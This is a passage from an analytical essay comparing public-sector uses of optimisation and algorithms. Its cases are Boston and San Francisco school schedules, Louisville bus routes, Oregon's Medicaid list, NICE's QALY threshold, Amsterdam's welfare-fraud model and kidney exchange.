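The plan succeeded by the district's own measures. It would also have saved $12 million a year, according to *Counterfactual Explanations for Linear Optimization* (2024), which gives the high school figures. The figures by race, from GBH's *Parents Demand District Ditch Early Classes for Elementary Students* (2017), show that the plan achieved equality among young children by giving many more of every group an early start. Goodman reports that about 54% of students in each major group would have started between 8:00 and 9:00,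 an increase for every group. A parents' group said in QUEST's *BPS's Office of Equity statement on start times* that fewer students in every group would start in that hour. Both could be right if the parents were counting only elementary schools, since the plan would have moved high schools into that favoured hour.

The new start times would have mainly helped teenagers and hurt mostly families with young children. Mendell Elementary School would have sent pupils home at 1:55 p.m. instead of 4:10, as WBUR's *After BPS Reschedules School Start Times By Computer, Parents Push Back* (2017) reports, and 17 schools would have opened at least two hours earlier. The Henderson School, which teaches disabled children alongside others, would have started at 7:15 instead of 8:30, even though the district had promised exceptions for schools with many medically fragile pupils. One father there needed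 almost two hours to get his three-year-old daughter, who used a feeding tube, out of the house.

More than 8,000 people signed a petition, and protesters carried signs such as "Families over algorithms". The MIT team noticed that most critics at a public meeting came from wealthier areas, but two civil rights groups also opposed the plan. Lawyers for Civil Rights' *Joint Statement on Boston Public Schools’ Re-evaluation of Bell Times* argued that dividing start times equally was not enough in a city with such unequal incomes. A family that cannot afford after-school care loses more from a 1:55 p.m. finish than one that can. On 22 December 2017, two weeks after the school committee unanimously approved the plan, the superintendent withdrew it because of the disruption to family schedules.

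Limiting disruption was not one of the five aims. The plan changed the start times of about 85% of schools, by a median of one hour. Goodman points out that the team could have given stability more weight, at some cost to equity. The district had consulted about 10,000 people without explaining how far start times might move. Most parents said they wanted a start between 8:00 and 8:30, and in Karp's *BPS Parent*, the father from the Henderson School complained that officials had largely ignored those answers. The district offered unhappy families after-school programmes and transfers, but did not offer to recalculate the start time for an individual school.

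Two of the team's members, Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin, tried a different approach in San Francisco with Zhen Lian. They gave officials a spreadsheet that let them tick the constraints they cared about and see good schedules within tens of seconds. *Let's Have a Conversation* (2026) says that principals and parents could explore the trade-offs too. The city changed the times of all 133 schools in 2021 and saved more than $5 million a year, according to *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*. INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025) reports that a majority of elementary school parents and staff approved in a 2022 survey.

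San Francisco had other advantages. A new state law required later starts for older pupils, and schools were teaching online during the pandemic, so families had less reason to resist a change to their routine. The success doesn't prove that the spreadsheet made the difference. It still counts against a strict reading of Rittel and Webber, because the city succeeded even though, as the researchers told UVA Darden, officials had faced "many competing objectives that are not even well-defined, let alone prioritized".

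An optimised bus plan failed in Louisville, Kentucky, where the school district was short of drivers in 2023 and paid a company $265,000 to redesign its routes (Hurst, 2023, *Don’t throw technology at it*). The new plan cut the number of routes from 730 to 600, and its first day was a disaster. *AI bus route fail* (2023) attributes the failure more to the objective than to the software, since a cut of that size makes some journeys much longer. Louisville cut its routes by 18%, whereas Boston had cut its fleet by 7%. The routing problem was tame in both cities, but Louisville probably had too little slack for any algorithm to find savings that large.

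### Oregon's first list

Around 1990 Oregon wanted to extend Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, to more residents by paying for fewer kinds of treatment. A state commission would rank the treatments, and the legislature would decide how far down the list the money could reach. For its first list, in 1990, the commission divided the cost of each treatment by the expected improvement in health and the number of years it would last. The figures for four treatments, which the physician David Hadorn published in 1991, show why the list caused an uproar:

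| Treatment | Benefit (0 to 1) | Years | Cost | Cost per unit of benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery for ectopic pregnancy | 0.71 | 48 | $4,015 | $118 |
| Capping a tooth | 0.08 | 4 | $38 | $119 |
| Splint for a jaw disorder | 0.16 | 5 | $99 | $123 |
| Removing an appendix | 0.97 | 48 | $5,744 | $123 |

An ectopic pregnancy can kill, yet surgery for it ranked just below capping a tooth, with almost the same score. For the price of one appendix operation, the state could cap about 150 teeth, which by the formula produced slightly more benefit. Most people think that saving somebody in immediate danger should come before any number of minor repairs, a view known as the rule of rescue, but the formula did not account for this.

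The commission abandoned the formula within a year. In 1991 it ranked more than 700 pairs of conditions and treatments by broad category, and its members moved items by hand where the order seemed wrong. Hadorn notes in *Oregon priority setting process* that this final method did not count cost directly, contrary to standard cost-effectiveness theory.

Oregon is weaker evidence against formulas than it looks, because the first list was also inaccurate. *Oregon's Medicaid Ranking and Cost-Effectiveness* (Tengs, Meyer and colleagues, 1996) compared each list with published studies of cost-effectiveness. The correlation was −0.08 for the 1990 list and 0.39 for the 1991 list, where 1 would mean that the rankings matched and 0 that they were unrelated. The commission's ranking therefore moved closer to the published findings when it stopped calculating cost-effectiveness and relied more on judgement.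 Bad data presumably caused some of the first list's problems, but better data would not have satisfied anyone who believed in the rule of rescue.

In August 1992 the federal government refused to approve the revised list. The commission had drawn on a telephone survey about how bad life would be with various conditions, and federal officials thought this undervalued the lives of disabled people. They approved an amended plan the next year. The dispute continued for decades, and *Support for SB1508, banning Quality Adjusted Life Years in the Prioritized List*, testimony on a 2024 bill, cites the 1992 refusal. In 2008 the state changed its ranking again, putting more emphasis on prevention and chronic disease, according to the Oregon Health Authority's *Prioritization Methodology* (2013).

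### The price of a healthy year in England

England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) has used a similar calculation for much longer. NICE advises the NHS on which medicines to fund and measures their benefit in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). One QALY is a year in perfect health, or the equivalent, such as two years in a state of health rated half as good. The weights for different states of health come from asking thousands of members of the public how bad each would be.

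For about two decades, NICE normally accepted a medicine if each extra QALY cost no more than £20,000 to £30,000. On 1 December 2025 the government announced that this threshold would rise to £25,000 to £35,000, which NICE (2025) expected to add three to five medicines a year to the roughly 70 that it assesses. NICE already recommended 91% of the medicines it assessed. Its committees also hear from patients and doctors, and companies can appeal.

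The new figure was part of a trade deal with the United States, in which Britain agreed to spend more on medicines in return for tariff-free exports, as OHE's *NICE’s new cost-effectiveness threshold* explains. It was not based on a new estimate of what a year of health is worth. NICE's chief executive said the change aimed to support the life sciences sector and the wider economy.

The main objection is that money spent on a new medicine could produce more health elsewhere in the NHS. *Avoiding opportunity cost neglect in cost-effectiveness analysis for health technology assessment* cites an estimate that £10 million of ordinary NHS spending produces 773 QALYs, or one for every £12,936. The same £10 million produces 333 QALYs when spent on a medicine at the old upper limit of £30,000 per QALY, and 286 at the new limit of £35,000. If the estimate is right, NICE could approve a medicine that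 helps the patients who take it but lowers the total number of QALYs the NHS produces. The estimate uses data from 2008–09, so the exact loss is uncertain, but the health department's figure of £15,000 per QALY leads to the same conclusion.

Some supporters of the rise appeal to inflation. Vallejo-Torres, Edney and Espinosa (2026) reply in *Politicised Changes to the NICE Threshold Risk Making Cost-Effectiveness Analysis Performative* that the threshold should reflect the health that other patients lose, so it should not rise automatically with prices. The drug industry's trade body, the ABPI, says in *Time to emphasise the economics in health economics* that critics overlook the wider economy. The ABPI has an obvious interest, but its argument has some merit, since lost exports also make people worse off. A government could decide that the economic benefits justify the loss of health to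 other NHS patients, but the threshold would then serve trade policy and no longer show how the NHS can get the most health from its budget.

Ministers also decided to take a limited power to set the standard threshold. In a consultation, 53% of respondents opposed applying this power to all NICE guidance that makes spending recommendations, often because they feared political interference, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Government to implement changes to NICE cost-effectiveness threshold*. The government replied that such questions should be under democratic control, which is close to Sætra's view that elected people should set the aims. NICE's independent committees still judge each medicine, but they now use the new threshold, which ministers agreed in trade talks.

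### Scoring people for welfare fraud

*Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025) describes Smart Check, an algorithm that Amsterdam began designing in 2019 to pick out welfare applications for investigation. That year it emerged that a Dutch government algorithm for detecting childcare benefit fraud had contributed to false accusations against nearly 35,000 parents, a scandal that brought down the government in 2021. Amsterdam officials wanted to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of investigations, and treat different groups fairly. They trained the system on 3,400 past investigations and had it score applicants on 15 characteristics, leaving out gender, nationality and age.

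The officials had to decide what "fair" meant. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the first version:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants whom the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Applicants whom it flagged wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| People with sound applications whom it flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
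| Flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures suggest bias against foreigners, and the last suggests bias against the Dutch. In general, no adjustment can equalise all four. Suppose 20 of 100 Dutch applicants and 40 of 100 foreign applicants made serious errors. In both groups, a model catches three-quarters of the errors and wrongly flags a tenth of the sound applications. It flags 23 Dutch applicants, 8 of them wrongly, and 36 foreign applicants, 6 of them wrongly. So 35% of the flags on Dutch applicants are wrong, compared with 17% of those on foreign applicants, even though the model wrongly flags the same share of sound applications in both groups.

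Amsterdam chose the second measure in the table because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. The team removed most of the gap between Dutch and foreign applicants by giving some past cases more weight in training, but the model became less fair to full-time parents. In a live trial on nearly 1,600 applications in 2023, the bias reversed, and the model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than foreign ones. It was also 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. The model increased the number of investigations and was no better than caseworkers at finding real errors.

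The city gives a more favourable account on Openresearch.amsterdam, in which the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false alarms, and the test for bias was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports' account of performance is more convincing because it is more detailed and rests on results that the city itself supplied. The city's view of the bias test is reasonable, though. If half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged a tenth of everyone, a gap of 22% would come to about 16 people, which could easily be due to chance.

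A council representing benefit recipients had rejected the project long before the trial. It argued in March 2022 that scoring everyone was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, asked why it did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to help but had not applied. A more accurate model would not have resolved either objection. The city ended the project in November 2023, after spending about €500,000, and went back to caseworkers, even though its own analysis had found them biased against women and Dutch nationals.

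Other systems had less careful designs. Hatipoğlu recounts that British officials used an algorithm to flag about 200,000 housing benefit claims for review, and two-thirds of those it rated high-risk were legitimate. A hit rate of one in three could still be far better than choosing claims at random, but it is a poor record for the claimants put under suspicion. Four Dutch local authorities used a system called SyRI, which combined records from several government bodies to find people who resembled known fraudsters. A court in The Hague ruled in February 2020 that it violated human rights and privacy law, according to DutchNews.nl's *Government's fraud algorithm SyRI breaks human rights, privacy law* (2020). The ruling shows that even an accurate system could be unlawful because of the data it uses and the secrecy around it.

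Critics of algorithmic government also often cite Australia's Robodebt scheme, but it is weak evidence against optimisation because it neither searched for a best policy nor learned from data. Robodebt averaged a person's annual income over the year's 26 fortnights and compared the result with their welfare records. Someone who earned $26,000 in the first half of a year and claimed benefits in the second would appear to have earned $1,000 in every fortnight, including those on benefits. The scheme made this crude arithmetical mistake on a very large scale, demanding repayment and leaving people to prove that the debts were wrong.

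### Matching kidneys

Kidney exchange is probably the most widely accepted use of optimisation in public life. A patient may have a relative who is willing to give a kidney but has an incompatible blood group or tissue type. Two such pairs can sometimes swap, with each donor giving to the other's patient. The economists Alvin Roth, Tayfun Sönmez and Utku Ünver showed in 2004 how to organise these swaps on a large scale.

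Choosing the swaps is a hard problem with a clear aim. Suppose pair A could swap with B or C, and B could also swap with D. If a hospital arranges the first swap it notices, between A and B, two patients receive kidneys, and C and D have nobody left to swap with. Matching A with C and B with D gives all four patients a kidney. With hundreds of pairs, only an algorithm can reliably find the best combination.

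Even kidney exchange requires value choices. Britain's scheme first looks for as many two-way swaps as possible, including those inside three-way exchanges, so that some operations can go ahead if one donor drops out. It then maximises the total number of transplants, and later breaks ties with points that favour, for example, patients who are hard to match. Rachel Freedman and colleagues tested another way to break ties, by asking members of the public to choose between imaginary patients. People preferred the young to the old and light drinkers to heavy ones. Using their answers to break ties would change which patients a programme saved, but not how many.

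The schemes also depend on hospitals' cooperation. Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues estimated in 2019 that fixing the American market's failures could increase exchange transplants by 30% to 63%. The shortfall arose partly because many hospitals arranged swaps among their own patients instead of submitting the pairs to a national pool, so a better matching algorithm there could not have matched them.

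### What separates the successes from the failures

| Case | Was the aim widely shared? | Could people see who lost? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston bus routes | Mostly | Hardly | Kept |
| Louisville bus routes | Mostly | Yes | Failed on the first day |
| Boston start times | Partly | Yes | Withdrawn |
| San Francisco start times | Partly | To some extent | Adopted |
| Oregon's first list | Partly | Yes | Replaced |
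| NICE | Partly | Only patients refused a medicine | Kept, with a new threshold |
| Smart Check | No | Yes | Dropped |
| Kidney exchange | Yes | Hardly | Kept |

Whether people agreed on the aim correctly predicts what happened with kidney exchange and Smart Check, but it does not explain what happened in Louisville or why NICE survived. Whether a decision created visible losers fits the outcomes better. For example, officials needed many rounds of public consultation to agree on a formula for allocating kidneys from dead donors, where giving a kidney to one patient makes another wait longer. Kidney exchange creates transplants that would not otherwise happen, and a patient who finds no match is usually no worse off than before.

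People notice some losses much more than others, though. Boston's old timetable also had losers, including tired teenagers and the black children who were three times as likely as white children to start before 8:00. They were used to it, and no new announcement drew attention to their losses. Patients can give interviews when NICE refuses them a medicine, but if it approves one that costs too much, the patients who lose care elsewhere will never know why. Visible losers therefore help explain which policies survive, but a surviving policy can do more harm than the one people rejected.

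Disagreement about a system's aim matters even when the system has harmed no one. Amsterdam's benefit recipients opposed Smart Check before it had wrongly flagged anyone in live use. A fairer or more accurate model might have harmed fewer people, but their advisory council would still have opposed scoring everyone to catch a few.

The evidence that appeals help a scheme last is the weakest. NICE has an appeal process and has lasted, while Boston's families could not ask for a new calculation for one school. But NICE differs from a school timetable in many other ways, and San Francisco's officials could change the schedule before anyone had to appeal. Appeals may also end a scheme, as the court challenge to SyRI did. The best reason for a right of appeal is that it can correct individual mistakes, such as a Robodebt demand or the Henderson School's start time, whether or not it makes the system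 popular.

Eight cases are too few to show which explanation is right, especially since anyone who judges how visible the losers were already knows how each case ended. Researchers and journalists also tend to write about scandals and striking successes. To find out how often optimisation works, somebody would have to follow every entry in a complete list of government algorithms, such as a public register, for several years.

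These systems were also much narrower than the AI planners people now imagine. A current AI model given Boston's promise to medically fragile pupils might well have flagged the problem at the Henderson School. But unless the district paid for more buses, the model would still have had to choose which other children waited at a bus stop at 6:30 in the morning.
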